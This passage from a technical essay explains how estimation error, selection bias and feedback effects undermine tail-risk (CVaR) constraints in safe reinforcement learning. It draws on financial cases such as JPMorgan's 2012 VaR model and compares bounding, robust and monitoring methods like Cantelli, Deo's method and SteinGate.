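The first sum covers the tail episodes. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. Training moves them in the opposite direction, so the actions in the worst episodes become less likely. At α = 5%, the other 95% of the episodes are used only to locate VaR. If all the tail episodes have the same cost, Cᵢ − VaR is zero for each of them and the policy doesn't change. This can happen early in training, for example when a robot in a maze fails in the same way every time.

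In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) identified a further problem, which they call blindness to success. In one of their tasks, an agent can take a short path past a guard, who may impose a large random penalty, or a longer path that avoids the guard. Suppose 97 of 100 episodes use the short path and three use the long one. At α = 5%, the update uses only the worst five episodes, all of which are short-path episodes with a high penalty. The three long-path episodes get zero weight, as do the 92 lucky short-path episodes, so the update doesn't distinguish a better strategy from good luck. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this traps training at a local optimum.

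Their solution starts by optimising the average return and gradually shifts to the tail. They also sample difficult conditions more often, which puts more useful episodes into each batch but requires control over the environment's randomness. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) object in *Return Capping* that the gradual shift can leave a policy stuck at the solution with the best average return. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with a risk-averse one. Mead and colleagues argue that this helps most when the two policies should behave alike in much of the environment.

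Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode but cap high returns. A successful episode now counts as better than average, so training makes its actions more likely, but returns above the cap count no more than returns at the cap. In terms of costs, they minimise the average of max(C, v), which treats every cost below a floor v as v. They prove that this gives the policy with the best CVaR if v is that policy's VaR. This is equivalent to fixing η in the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression at its value for the best policy. The best policy's VaR is unknown, so they approximate it with a running average of VaR estimates from recent batches. Capping consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with.

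*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) reports that return capping still learned less from successes than the paper's own method when training a simulated four-legged robot. That method maximises the average return and uses CVaR only as a constraint, so every episode contributes to the main objective. Training was unstable without a limit on the size of the penalty updates. The tests used α = 25%, which leaves many more tail episodes than 1% would. The constraint also followed the policy's recent VaR, so it pushed the policy to improve but did not enforce a fixed safety limit.

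These changes make better use of the data during training. The CVaR estimate of the policy that comes out still has selection bias.

### Removing the bias after selection

The most direct remedy is to estimate the selected policy's risk again on fresh episodes. In the example with 100 policies, if costs have exponential tails and α = 1%, estimating each policy's risk with a 10% standard error takes about 630 episodes, or 63,000 in total. Running another 630 for the selected policy adds only 1% to that total. The new estimate averages 30 instead of 22.5, apart from the small bias of the plain estimator, and will usually show that the policy breaks the limit.

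The developer can also choose more accurately by running the ten best candidates for 6,300 new episodes each. This doubles the total number of episodes and reduces each estimate's standard error to about 3%. If the ten are equally risky, the lowest new estimate is only about 5% too low on average.

Greenberg and colleagues checked each policy on held-out validation episodes every ten training steps, kept the version with the best validation CVaR and then tested it separately. The separate test matters because, with 50 equally risky versions and independent errors of 10%, the best validation result would understate the risk by 22% on average. Danielsson and Zhou recommend that banks keep risk takers from learning how the controls work. Similarly, the developer of a learned policy can keep the test layouts and random seeds out of training.

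Fresh episodes expose a critic's errors as well as sampling luck, but not hazards that are missing from the simulator.

Regularisation reduces the bias during the search by penalising extreme solutions. *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with ℓ₂ regularization* (Papp, Caccioli and Kondor, 2016) adds a penalty on the sum of squared portfolio weights. The penalty removes the point at which the problem has no finite solution and reduces the data needed for a given error by a factor of up to about four. For 100 assets and a 10% error, that would mean roughly 900 observations instead of 3,500. With a stronger penalty or much less data, the penalty almost entirely determines the portfolio.

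The factor of four is probably optimistic for other problems, because the penalty pulls the portfolio towards equal weights, which are the correct answer in this model. The equivalent for a policy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. This leaves the optimiser less room to exploit errors, but it also rules out better policies that behave very differently. It offers little protection if the reference policy has a dangerous tail.

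## When acting on a tail limit changes the risk

Selection bias arises because a search exploits errors in an estimate, but even an estimate that was accurate when made can become wrong because someone acts on it. When a limit binds, the people or programs subject to it change what they do, and that can change the risk. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes risk in financial markets as a fixed point. Let K be the forecast CVaR and f(K) the true CVaR once everyone has acted on that forecast. The forecast is right only if f(K) = K. A backtest on episodes from before anyone acted on the forecast doesn't check whether that condition holds.

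### JPMorgan's new VaR model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In 2012, it lost billions of dollars on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Its positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the trader responsible for them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and the bank's own task force published detailed accounts in 2013.

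| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | The credit portfolio pushes the whole bank's VaR above its $125 million limit for four days, and executives temporarily raise the limit to $140 million |
| Late January | A new VaR model takes effect, and the unit's VaR falls from $132 million to $66 million |
| End of March | The portfolio's net size reaches $157 billion, up from $51 billion at the start of the year |
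| May 10 | The bank withdraws the model and restates the unit's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million |
| End of December | Losses have reached at least $6.2 billion |

Part of the fall in VaR came from a spreadsheet error. According to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, a formula meant to calculate relative changes in rates divided the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%.

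Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank partly blamed this error for the loss. The task force did not attribute the whole 50% fall in VaR to the halved volatility, because the error may not have affected every instrument and changes in the estimated correlations would have offset some of its effect. It also found that the bank's model reviewers had required only limited backtesting.

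The new model directly caused the reported VaR to halve and the breach to end, although the portfolio had not shrunk. It did not directly cause the trading losses. The traders were already adding to the portfolio in January, and they lost money because prices moved against positions that were too large to sell quickly. With the new figure, however, they could keep buying without breaking the VaR limit. Under the old model, the unit's VaR would have averaged $129 million, far above its own limit of $95 million.

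It is less clear whether the old figure would have stopped them. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the lower VaR enabled the unit to take much more risk. But the unit breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times between January and April, and by April it exceeded one of them, on sensitivity to credit spreads, by more than 1,000%. The new model probably removed one of several warnings that managers were already ignoring.

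Forensic Legibility traces the fault to who proposed the change. The bank formally approved the new model, but the proposal came from the unit whose positions would look less risky under it. A team that trains a policy and also maintains its cost critic has the same conflict of interest. The sign of this problem is a breach that ends when the team changes the critic but not the policy. Running the old and new critics on the same frozen policy shows how much of the improvement comes from the critic.

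### Forced selling under shared limits

VaR models usually treat market prices as unaffected by the bank's own actions. But when many traders respond to the same prices under similar limits, their responses also move those prices.

If an asset's price falls and becomes more volatile, measured risk rises, and traders close to their limits have to sell. Macrosynergy's *Risk (management) shocks* explains that, under a fixed risk budget, a doubling of estimated VaR or CVaR forces an institution to sell half its position. The sales push the price down further, which raises measured risk again. This can happen even when each trader's risk estimate is accurate at the time and each sale is sensible for the trader who makes it.

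The strength of the loop depends on how much of the market takes part. Suppose a 1% price fall raises measured risk by 10%, so every trader at the limit sells about 9% of their holdings, and these sales lower the price by a further g%. If each later fall is g times the one before, the total fall is 1 + g + g² + … percent, which equals 1/(1 − g) percent when g is below 1.

| Further fall caused by each 1% fall (g) | Total fall after a 1% shock |
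|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.45% | 1.8% |
| 0.9% | 10% |
| 1% or more | No limit within the model |

If only half as many traders have to sell, g drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and the total fall shrinks from 10% to 1.8%. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, give two conditions for the loop: traders react to market outcomes, and their actions affect those outcomes. They consider it reasonable to treat risk as external when traders' positions and strategies are diverse.

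A well-documented example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits a fund's losses by selling shares as prices fall. Formal programs of this kind covered about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value before the crash. Between Wednesday, October 14 and Friday, October 16, the market fell by around 10%. Under their rules, the funds should have sold about $12 billion in that time, but they sold only about $4 billion, so they began Monday with a large backlog of sales. US share prices fell by more than 20% that day. The Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for the US president, attributed the size and speed of the fall to such strategies.

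The economist Richard Roll disagreed in 1988. He compared 23 national stock markets, all of which fell that October, and found that the US decline was among the smallest in local currency. Markets with computer-directed trading fell no further than the others. This is good evidence against portfolio insurance as the main cause of a worldwide crash, but it doesn't settle whether the rules made the US market fall faster or further on the Monday, particularly since national markets influence each other.

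The crash also predates the general use of VaR limits. In 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, the forced selling that Danielsson and Shin describe came mainly from margin calls, lenders' demands for more collateral. In simulations by Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (*Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, 2001), widespread use of VaR limits led to lower prices, deeper and longer troughs, and higher volatility than in the same model without them. The simulations show that the loop is possible under the model's assumptions, but they don't measure how much VaR limits have contributed to any real crash.

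### What a fleet with one critic would need in common

Sharing a critic is not enough to create this loop. If robots in separate warehouses use the same faulty critic, they may all fail in the same way, but one robot's response can't increase the risk for another. The loop needs four things:

- Inputs that change together, so that many agents' estimates rise at about the same time.
- Limits and responses similar enough that many agents do the same thing when their estimates rise.
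- A shared environment in which that response increases the risk for other agents.
- Enough affected agents to outweigh whatever would otherwise absorb the disturbance, such as spare space or agents that behave differently.

Robots that share a warehouse's aisles could meet all four conditions. Suppose the critic predicts more collisions in crowded aisles, and a robot slows down when its predicted CVaR exceeds the limit. Slower robots spend longer in the aisles, which increases crowding and raises the predictions again. The fleet can end up in gridlock even if the critic's predictions are accurate at every step. If the robots moved to a holding area instead of slowing down, the same critic and limit would reduce crowding.

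A small trial might not reveal the problem. Danielsson and Shin compare financial markets with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, which pushed the bridge further in the same direction. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, but grew sharply when ten more joined them. A fleet could have a similar threshold, so a trial with ten robots is weak evidence about a warehouse with 200.

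A sign of this feedback loop is that other agents' risk estimates rise soon after some agents respond to their own. An operator can test for the loop in simulation by making a random half of the fleet ignore the limit, then comparing congestion and collisions with runs in which every robot obeys it. The only evidence here that the loop occurs in fleets sharing a learned critic is an analogy with markets and bridges.

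### Each update changes what the estimate describes

Updating a single learned policy can also make its tail estimate out of date. The algorithm estimates the tail of the current policy's outcome distribution and uses that estimate to choose an update, but the updated policy has a different tail.

A very small change to a policy can make it break a tail limit. Suppose the limit on CVaR at α = 5% is 25, and a policy takes a dangerous action with a probability of 0.001% at each of 1,000 steps. The action always ends the episode with a cost of 100. About 1% of episodes fail, so CVaR is about 20 and the policy meets the limit. If an update raises the probability to 0.002%, CVaR rises to about 40 and the policy breaks the limit.

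Gao and colleagues include the effect of an update in their theorem about EVO, the algorithm that adds a fitted tail quantile q to the average cost. In simplified notation, their bound is

average cost after the update ≤ d − q + 2γεD/(1 − γ)²

Here D is the average share of action probability that the update moves, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 19,800 × ε × D. If ε is 0.1 and D is 1%, the term is 19.8, so the theorem guarantees an average cost within d only if q is at least 19.8. This is a worst case, and the actual increase may be far smaller.

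The theorem's guarantee also depends on the value of q for the updated policy. When EVO chooses the update, that policy hasn't run yet and the tail of its costs is unobserved, so the algorithm has to fit q to costs from the current and earlier policies.

This problem shows up as a jump in the exceedance rate in the first new episodes after an update, relative to the forecast made before it. Changing the policy changes the distribution, and Gao and colleagues try to correct old samples for the difference. They don't report how far the tail moved in a typical update, so the practical size of the effect on their tasks is unknown.

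### Safer policies produce less tail data

Successful training leaves fewer failures from which to estimate the tail. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the expected number of failures in 1,000 episodes drops from ten to 0.1. The worst 1% still contains ten episodes, but most of them now have only minor costs or none.

Gao and colleagues report that extreme costs became increasingly rare during training and that, without samples from earlier policies, the GPD fit became too sensitive to individual values. This is direct evidence that the shortage of extreme costs made the estimate less stable, although they did not compare the fitted tail with a known true tail.

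Old samples supply more extremes, but they come from earlier versions of the policy. EVO also replays extreme samples more often than ordinary ones, which can help a policy learn from them. But if a critic is trained on failures replayed ten times as often, without correcting for this, it will greatly overestimate how common failures are.

Losing tail data can also cause a policy to return to dangerous behavior. Suppose an algorithm lowers its penalty on cost while recent estimates are below the limit. After a long run without failures, the estimate approaches zero, the penalty falls and the policy goes back to behavior that is faster but more dangerous. The resulting failures raise the penalty, and the cycle repeats. Methods with adjustable penalties are known to produce oscillating costs, and Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Stooke and colleagues designed to reduce them. But a penalty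 that reacts too slowly can also cause oscillation, so oscillation alone doesn't prove that the algorithm has run out of tail data.

For a more specific check, the developer can count the failures that come from the current policy. The developer can also remove the largest cost and repeat the estimate. If nine tail episodes cost 20 and one costs 200, their average is 38 with the largest cost and 20 without it. The estimate could change just as much when that episode drops out of the buffer.

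### When the estimate is too high

Overestimating risk can make a policy stop working. In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd predicts so much uncertainty about where people will walk that every path looks unsafe, so it stops or makes unnecessary detours. They traced the problem to planners that ignore how people and robots make room for each other. Such a planner overestimates the risk because it leaves out how people will react to the robot's movements.

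Stopping can also cause harm. A delivery robot that halts in a corridor may incur no collision cost in its own episode while blocking an evacuation route. A growing share of episodes with low measured cost and little progress on the task is the sign of this problem. In a milder example, EVO's test with a constant quantile, the policy met its cost limit by giving up reward, although this doesn't show that the constant overestimated the tail.

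An overestimate can also lead a policy to riskier behaviour. Suppose the limit is 25 and a familiar route has a true CVaR of 20 but an estimate of 30. The critic was trained on few episodes from another route and estimates its CVaR at 15, although the true figure is 60. The constraint rules out the acceptable route and permits the dangerous one. Both errors contribute to the harm, so checking only the route the policy has abandoned would miss the underestimate.

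JPMorgan's traders made a comparable substitution, though not because of an overestimated tail. Managers had asked the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The unit bought offsetting positions instead of selling risky ones, the usual method, and this made the portfolio larger and more complex. According to the Senate subcommittee, the strategy increased the risk-weighted assets it was meant to reduce.

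For learned policies, the only evidence that an overestimated tail leads to a more dangerous substitute is an analogy with such cases. A developer can check for this substitution by recording how much data the critic had near each action the policy takes. If the policy shifts towards actions with little data just after the limit starts to bind, that suggests it is avoiding measured risk by choosing actions whose risk is poorly measured.

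### When a low estimate removes its own cause

A low risk estimate can lead people to remove the safeguards that made it low. Suppose a robot gets into a dangerous situation in 1% of episodes, and a human supervisor prevents failure in nine out of ten of them, so the failure rate is 0.1%. If each failure has a cost of 100, CVaR at α = 1% is 10, which is within a limit of 25. The developer decides the supervisor is no longer needed. Without the supervisor, the failure rate rises to 1% and CVaR to 100. The estimate of 10 was correct only for the supervised robot.

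Precise-looking figures make such decisions easier to defend. Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures* quotes Danielsson and Zhou's recommendation to publish the actual confidence bounds of a risk forecast, not just its standard error. Wide bounds would discourage a developer from treating an estimate of 10 as proof of a large margin. But they wouldn't prevent the mistake in the example, because even a perfectly precise estimate would still describe the system with its supervisor.

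Some evidence of how people respond to apparent safety comes from finance. Danielsson and Shin report that calm markets before the 1998 crisis gave traders a false sense of security and encouraged them to borrow more. They did not run a controlled test of how publishing a risk figure affects behavior. The claim that a precise tail estimate leads developers of learned policies to drop safeguards rests on an analogy with these traders.

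The sign of this problem would be a decision record that gives the estimate as the reason for removing a safeguard that was active during data collection. Before removing it, the developer can check the effect by logging every intervention and rerunning those episodes in a simulator with the safeguard switched off. If that isn't possible, counting each intervention as a failure gives a cautious figure. In the example, 1,000 episodes would contain about one failure and nine interventions, so the failure rate without the supervisor would be about 1% by this count.

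## Setting margins, floors and fallbacks for an uncertain estimate

The simplest way to allow for error in an estimated CVaR is to compare the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the estimate itself:

estimate + z × standard error ≤ d

For 95% confidence and roughly normal errors, z is 1.645.

### A confidence bound for one policy

Suppose the limit is 25 at α = 1%, and a tester runs a frozen policy for 10,000 new episodes. The estimated VaR is 12, and the 100 worst episodes have an average cost of 20 with a standard deviation of 10. The earlier variance formula gives a standard error of √((10² + 0.99 × 8²)/100) = 1.28. The margin is 2.1 and the bound is 22.1, so the policy passes. If the same VaR, average and standard deviation came from 1,000 episodes, the standard error would be 4.0 and the bound 26.6, so the policy would fail.

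As a training constraint, this rule discourages a policy from adopting behavior whose risk is poorly measured, because a larger standard error raises the bound. But the bound is still too low if the batch doesn't include the largest costs.

An allowance for unseen failures fixes this if costs have a known maximum b. Before the test, the tester defines a severe failure, for example any cost above 80. If none occurs in N episodes, the rule of three limits their rate to 3/N. The CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs, so severe failures can add at most 3b/(αN) to CVaR. To keep the total error probability at 5%, the tester gives each part 2.5%, which raises z to 1.96 and the 3 to 3.7. With b = 100, the results are:

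| Episodes | Standard error | Bound from sampling error alone | Bound including unseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 20,000 | 0.9 | 21.5 | 23.6 |

With the allowance, the policy needs the larger run to pass.

A cost critic has no such standard error, only the margin of δ/√α described earlier, where δ is the error in its learned quantiles. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* also shows that the guarantee is much weaker if training limits only the critic's average cost. With d = 25, α = 1% and δ = 0.5, the true CVaR could then be as high as (d + δ)/α = 2,550, compared with 30 if training limits the critic's CVaR.

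### Kaji and Kang's adjustment

A limit based on an estimated VaR fails more often than intended. In Kaji and Kang's simulations with 200 observations, in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* (2020), outcomes exceeded one standard estimate of the 1% VaR about 1.5% of the time. To account for estimation error, they split the tail fraction α into q + r and use the upper confidence bound on VaR(q) at confidence 1 − r as the limit. A new outcome exceeds the true VaR(q) with probability at most q, and the bound is too low with probability at most r, so a new outcome exceeds the bound with probability at most α. The same split works for CVaR.

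They recommend r = 1/N. For the example with 10,000 episodes, q is 0.99% and z is 3.72, which gives a bound of 24.9, just inside the limit. With 1,000 episodes the bound is about 34. The tester must choose r before seeing the data, because searching for the split with the lowest bound invalidates the guarantee.

Kaji and Kang applied this at α = 5% to two bank stocks and a stock index. With 293 days of returns, or about 15 tail observations, the CVaR bounds were 57% to 66% above the plain estimates. With 6,260 days, or about 313 tail observations, they were 12% to 17% above. The method assumes that the confidence interval is valid, which is doubtful at 99.7% confidence with 15 tail observations.

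When no confidence interval is available, they suggest doubling the estimate. Doubling is a reasonable rule of thumb for moderately heavy tails, but, like the Basel multiplier, it can't correct an estimate of zero.

### Bounds from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the tail by using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

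P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

Setting t = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the constraint

μ + σ × √(1/α − 1) ≤ d

The left-hand side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance can have. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of episodes, with a cost of 100 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, reaches this maximum at α = 1%. Its mean cost is 1, and its standard deviation and the multiplier are both 9.95, so the bound is 1 + 9.95 × 9.95 = 100. Most policies have a CVaR well below their bound. If the policy in the example has a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, its bound is 31.8, so it fails the test however many episodes the tester runs.

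The constraint is steadier at small α than a CVaR constraint, but it reduces reward. Tangri and Calliess allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit and trained each method 30 times. The table compares their method, Canary, with one that constrains an estimated CVaR. A run counts as safe if its violation rate averaged 2% or less in the second half of training.

| Task | Violation rate, Canary | Violation rate, CVaR | Safe runs, Canary | Safe runs, CVaR | Reward, Canary | Reward, CVaR |
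|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt: a walking robot with a limited battery | 0.2% | 3.8% | 100% | 0% | 81 | 123 |
| PointGoal: navigation around hazards | 1.1% | 1.5% | 87% | 87% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| IcyLake: a grid with icy tiles | 1.6% | 2.0% | 87% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Canary earned 28% to 38% less reward than the other method. On EcoAnt, it earned less because it met a limit that the other method broke. On PointGoal, both methods were equally reliable, but rewards varied so much between runs that the difference in reward could be chance.

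On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run ended up slightly violating its own Cantelli constraint. The policies still mostly met the 2% limit because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. A normal approximation would have been dangerous, because it predicts violation rates about two million times too low on EcoAnt and 30,000 times too low on PointGoal.

A designer who can assume a maximum for the average squared cost can use another bound. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) gives a general bound on moments, which implies that CVaR is at most √(E[C²]/α), or 36 for the example policy. Neither bound helps if a rare failure is missing from the data, because the estimated variance is then too low as well.

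### The worst case over plausible tails

Robust methods choose a set of distributions close to the fitted one and use the highest CVaR in the set:

worst-case CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) × max over P in the set of E_P[max(C − η, 0)] }

The result depends heavily on how the designer measures closeness. One choice is the Wasserstein distance, here the average amount outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of ρ, the worst case moves only the tail and adds ρ/α to CVaR. A radius of 0.1 adds 10 at α = 1% and 100 at α = 0.1%. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) also finds Wasserstein sets conservative, because the heaviness of the worst-case tail doesn't depend on the fitted tail.

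*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) proves that several standard sets increasingly exaggerate risk as α shrinks. With a chi-squared set, which penalises squared changes in probability, a CVaR that should grow like α^(−ξ) grows like α^(−2ξ) instead. Deo's alternative has three steps.

1. Use the observed costs up to an intermediate level, such as the worst 10%.
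2. Estimate the tail's heaviness from the costs beyond that level and extend the curve.
3. Find the worst case in a set whose penalty grows exponentially with the ratio between a distribution's probabilities and the fitted ones. This excludes tails heavier than the fitted one.

For this set, the worst-case CVaR grows at the same rate as the true CVaR. For power-law tails, this has been proved only for their logarithms, so the worst-case CVaR could still be off by a constant factor.

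In a test with ξ = 1/3, α = 1% and a radius of 0.1, Deo's method gave 1.1 times the true CVaR. The chi-squared set gave 1.9 times the true value with the same fitted tail and 0.3 times with a normal tail. The 1.1 result makes Deo's method look more accurate than it is, because two large errors nearly cancel. The extended curve alone gives a CVaR 37% too low, and the worst-case step raises it by at least 70%. At this radius, the set includes distributions in which outcomes that should occur 0.2% of the time occur 1% of the time, so the worst case is at least the fitted CVaR at α = 0.2%. For the example policy, with a GPD that matches its tail, this lower bound is about 35.

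The method still did well on simulated data. With 500 observations, its result was at or above the true CVaR in more than 95% of runs. When Deo replaced 10% of the heavy-tailed data with lognormal outcomes, that share fell to between 87% and 93%, compared with 60% to 70% for a Wasserstein set.

An uncertainty set that excludes heavier tails also excludes failure modes missing from the data. In the earlier extrapolation example, a failure that cost 100 and occurred in 0.05% of episodes raised CVaR at α = 0.1% from 8.7 to about 55. Deo's set would exclude that distribution, because the fitted curve makes such costs tens of thousands of times rarer. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.05 includes it, since 0.05% of outcomes move by at most 100. That set gives a worst case of 58.7, so the caution that Deo criticises is useful here. A designer who knows the maximum cost could set the radius to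 3b/N, which adds the same 3b/(αN) as the rule of three.

### Distribution-free calibration

*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses data to draw a confidence band around the whole cost distribution. The band gives an upper bound on every quantile, and averaging those bounds over the worst fraction α gives a bound on CVaR:

CVaR(α) ≤ (1/α) × ∫ U(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

Here U(u) is the upper bound on VaR(u). The method doesn't assume a particular tail shape, but it needs independent data from the deployment population and a maximum cost.

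Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is the simplest case and uses a band of equal width everywhere. As shown earlier, 10,000 episodes are too few for it at α = 1%, so it gives only the maximum possible cost, here 100. *Quantile Risk Control* uses a band that is narrower in the tail. But any such band must leave a probability of about 3/N above the highest observed cost, so it always includes an allowance for unseen failures.

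Designers can use these bounds to choose a trained system's setting. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies tail calibration to language models, where the setting might be the strictness of a filter on harmful answers. With 20 candidate settings, a designer could compute each bound at 99.75% confidence and pick the least strict setting whose bound is within the limit. This splits a 5% error probability evenly among the candidates, which prevents selection bias. It also makes the chosen filter stricter, so it blocks more harmless answers.

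According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), the band method often overestimates risk, and later work gets tighter bounds by adding a correction to the risk computed from the sample. This approach is similar to the confidence bound at the start of this section.

### The same policy under each method

The table shows the methods applied to the example policy, with 10,000 episodes, an estimate of 20 and a limit of 25. The higher the bound, the more reward the designer has to give up to meet the limit.

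| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | Normal errors, no missing failures | About 100 tail episodes | 22.1 |
| Confidence bound with unseen failures | Normal errors, maximum cost of 100 | About 200 tail episodes to pass here | 26.2 |
| Kaji and Kang | Interval valid at 99.99% confidence | Several hundred tail episodes | 24.9 |
| Cantelli | Accurate mean and variance | Many episodes with some cost | 31.8 |
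| Wasserstein set, radius 0.1 | Truth lies within the radius | Enough to justify the radius | 30 |
| Deo, radius 0.1 | Tail no heavier than the fitted one | 500 episodes in Deo's tests | At least 35 |
| Equal-width band | Maximum cost of 100 | More than 15,000 episodes | 100 |

For a policy that can run in a simulator, the confidence bound with an allowance for unseen failures is usually the best choice. Running more episodes shrinks both the bound's margin and the allowance, whereas the radius of a robust set is largely a matter of judgment.

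### Safeguards that need no tail estimate

A hard limit on actions, such as a maximum speed enforced outside the learned policy, can reduce the highest possible cost, b. Halving b also halves the number of clean episodes needed to show that a policy meets its cost limit. But a limit on each action doesn't limit the total cost, since many small costs can add up.

A cost budget directly limits an episode's total cost. Suppose a controller hands over to a simple fallback policy, such as stopping at the roadside, once the accumulated cost reaches 15. If the last step before the handover and the fallback together add at most 10, no episode's total exceeds 25, so CVaR is at most 25 at every α. The method requires measuring costs as they occur, and it fails if a single step can add 100.

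Control has to actually switch to the fallback. Two methods, Sauté and Simmer, only show the policy how much of its budget remains. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a navigation task, and late in training 44% of Sauté's episodes and 14% of Simmer's still broke the limit.

Testers should start the fallback in the dangerous states where it would take over. Suppose it takes over in 2% of episodes and succeeds in all 300 test takeovers. Its failure rate is then at most 1%, so it fails in at most 0.02% of all episodes. With a cost of 100 per failure, this adds at most 2 to CVaR at α = 1%. Getting the same bound by testing complete episodes would take 15,000 episodes. The calculation doesn't cover failures that happen before the fallback takes over.

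A cap on exposure limits how many episodes run before anyone reviews the results. After 10,000 clean test episodes, the failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 26% in 1,000 deployed episodes and 3% in 100. The cap should also limit how many robots run at once, because a shared fault can affect all of them before anyone reacts.

### Monitoring the cost tail with SteinGate

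SteinGate, the method that Chemingui and colleagues propose, checks recent episodes during training and switches between two modes. It divides each episode cost by the limit and counts anything above 1 as 1. It then compares the batch with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behavior. In simplified form, the score is

U = R + λ × [max(a₀* − a₀, 0) + max(a₁ − a₁*, 0) + w × D]

Here R is the risk of the reference distribution, a₀ is the share of episodes with zero cost, and a₁ is the share with a violation. The starred values are the targets for a₀ and a₁. The remaining share is w, and D measures how far the costs in between depart from the reference shape. If U is within a set threshold, training improves the reward. Otherwise it only reduces cost.

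The table covers the last fifth of training on four simulated tasks, with a limit of 25. Each entry gives the share of episodes within the limit, then the average reward in those episodes.

| Task | Constrained policy optimization | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 26%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 78%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
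| CarCircle1 | 58%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate kept about as many episodes within the limit as EVO and earned more reward, especially on the two goal tasks. Chemingui and colleagues had to choose some of EVO's settings themselves, so a better-tuned EVO might narrow the gap.

These results provide little information about CVaR. SteinGate treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 2,500, so it responds to how often episodes exceed the limit of 25 but not to how far they exceed it. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of episodes exceeded the limit, so even the VaR at α = 1% was above 25.

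The batches are also too small to reveal rare failures. The goal tasks used 16 episodes per batch, and if 5% of episodes violate the constraint, 44% of such batches contain no violation. When a batch has almost no violations and its average risk is below the reference, SteinGate uses that average instead of the more cautious score. SteinGate's theoretical guarantee is weak at this batch size. With 16 episodes and δ = 5%, the allowance for error in a₀ and a₁ alone is 0.77λ, while going from no violations to a violation in every episode adds at most λ to the score.

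SteinGate's recovery mode changes how the policy trains. Canary does something similar. If no small update can satisfy the Cantelli constraint, it reduces the violation, and if no small update can bring the mean within the limit either, it reduces the mean first. A deployed policy needs a different response, such as switching to the tested fallback. An operator could use the running product from the e-backtest to trigger the switch, but any monitor that waits for failures reacts only after some have happened. If the failure rate jumps to 1%, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no failure in the next 300 episodes. The exposure cap therefore has to cover the time before the monitor reacts.

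### What the number of exceedances supports

The right method depends mainly on how many harmful episodes beyond the target VaR the tester has seen from the frozen policy. Harmless episodes don't count, even those in the worst fraction α. The cut-offs in this table are judgments based on the calculations above and in earlier sections, not established standards. If the fitted ξ is close to 0.5 or higher, the tester should use the row above the one that matches their count.

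| Harmful exceedances | What the tester may claim | Suitable method | What must back it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | With 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 3/N and a CVaR of at most 3b/(αN) | Rule of three, with no point estimate | An enforced maximum cost, a tested fallback and a tight exposure cap |
| Under 20 | A rough figure, with a true CVaR that could be twice as high | Doubled estimate, or a GPD fit repeated at several thresholds | The same safeguards, and importance sampling to find more failures |
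| About 100 | A CVaR with a standard error of roughly 3% to 10% | Confidence bound with an allowance for unseen failures | New episodes after selection, a backtest with its power stated, a monitor and a fallback |
| Several hundred | A CVaR below the limit with 95% confidence, for the population tested | The same bound, or Kaji and Kang's stricter one | A backtest, checks against real operation, and a monitor with a fallback in case conditions change |
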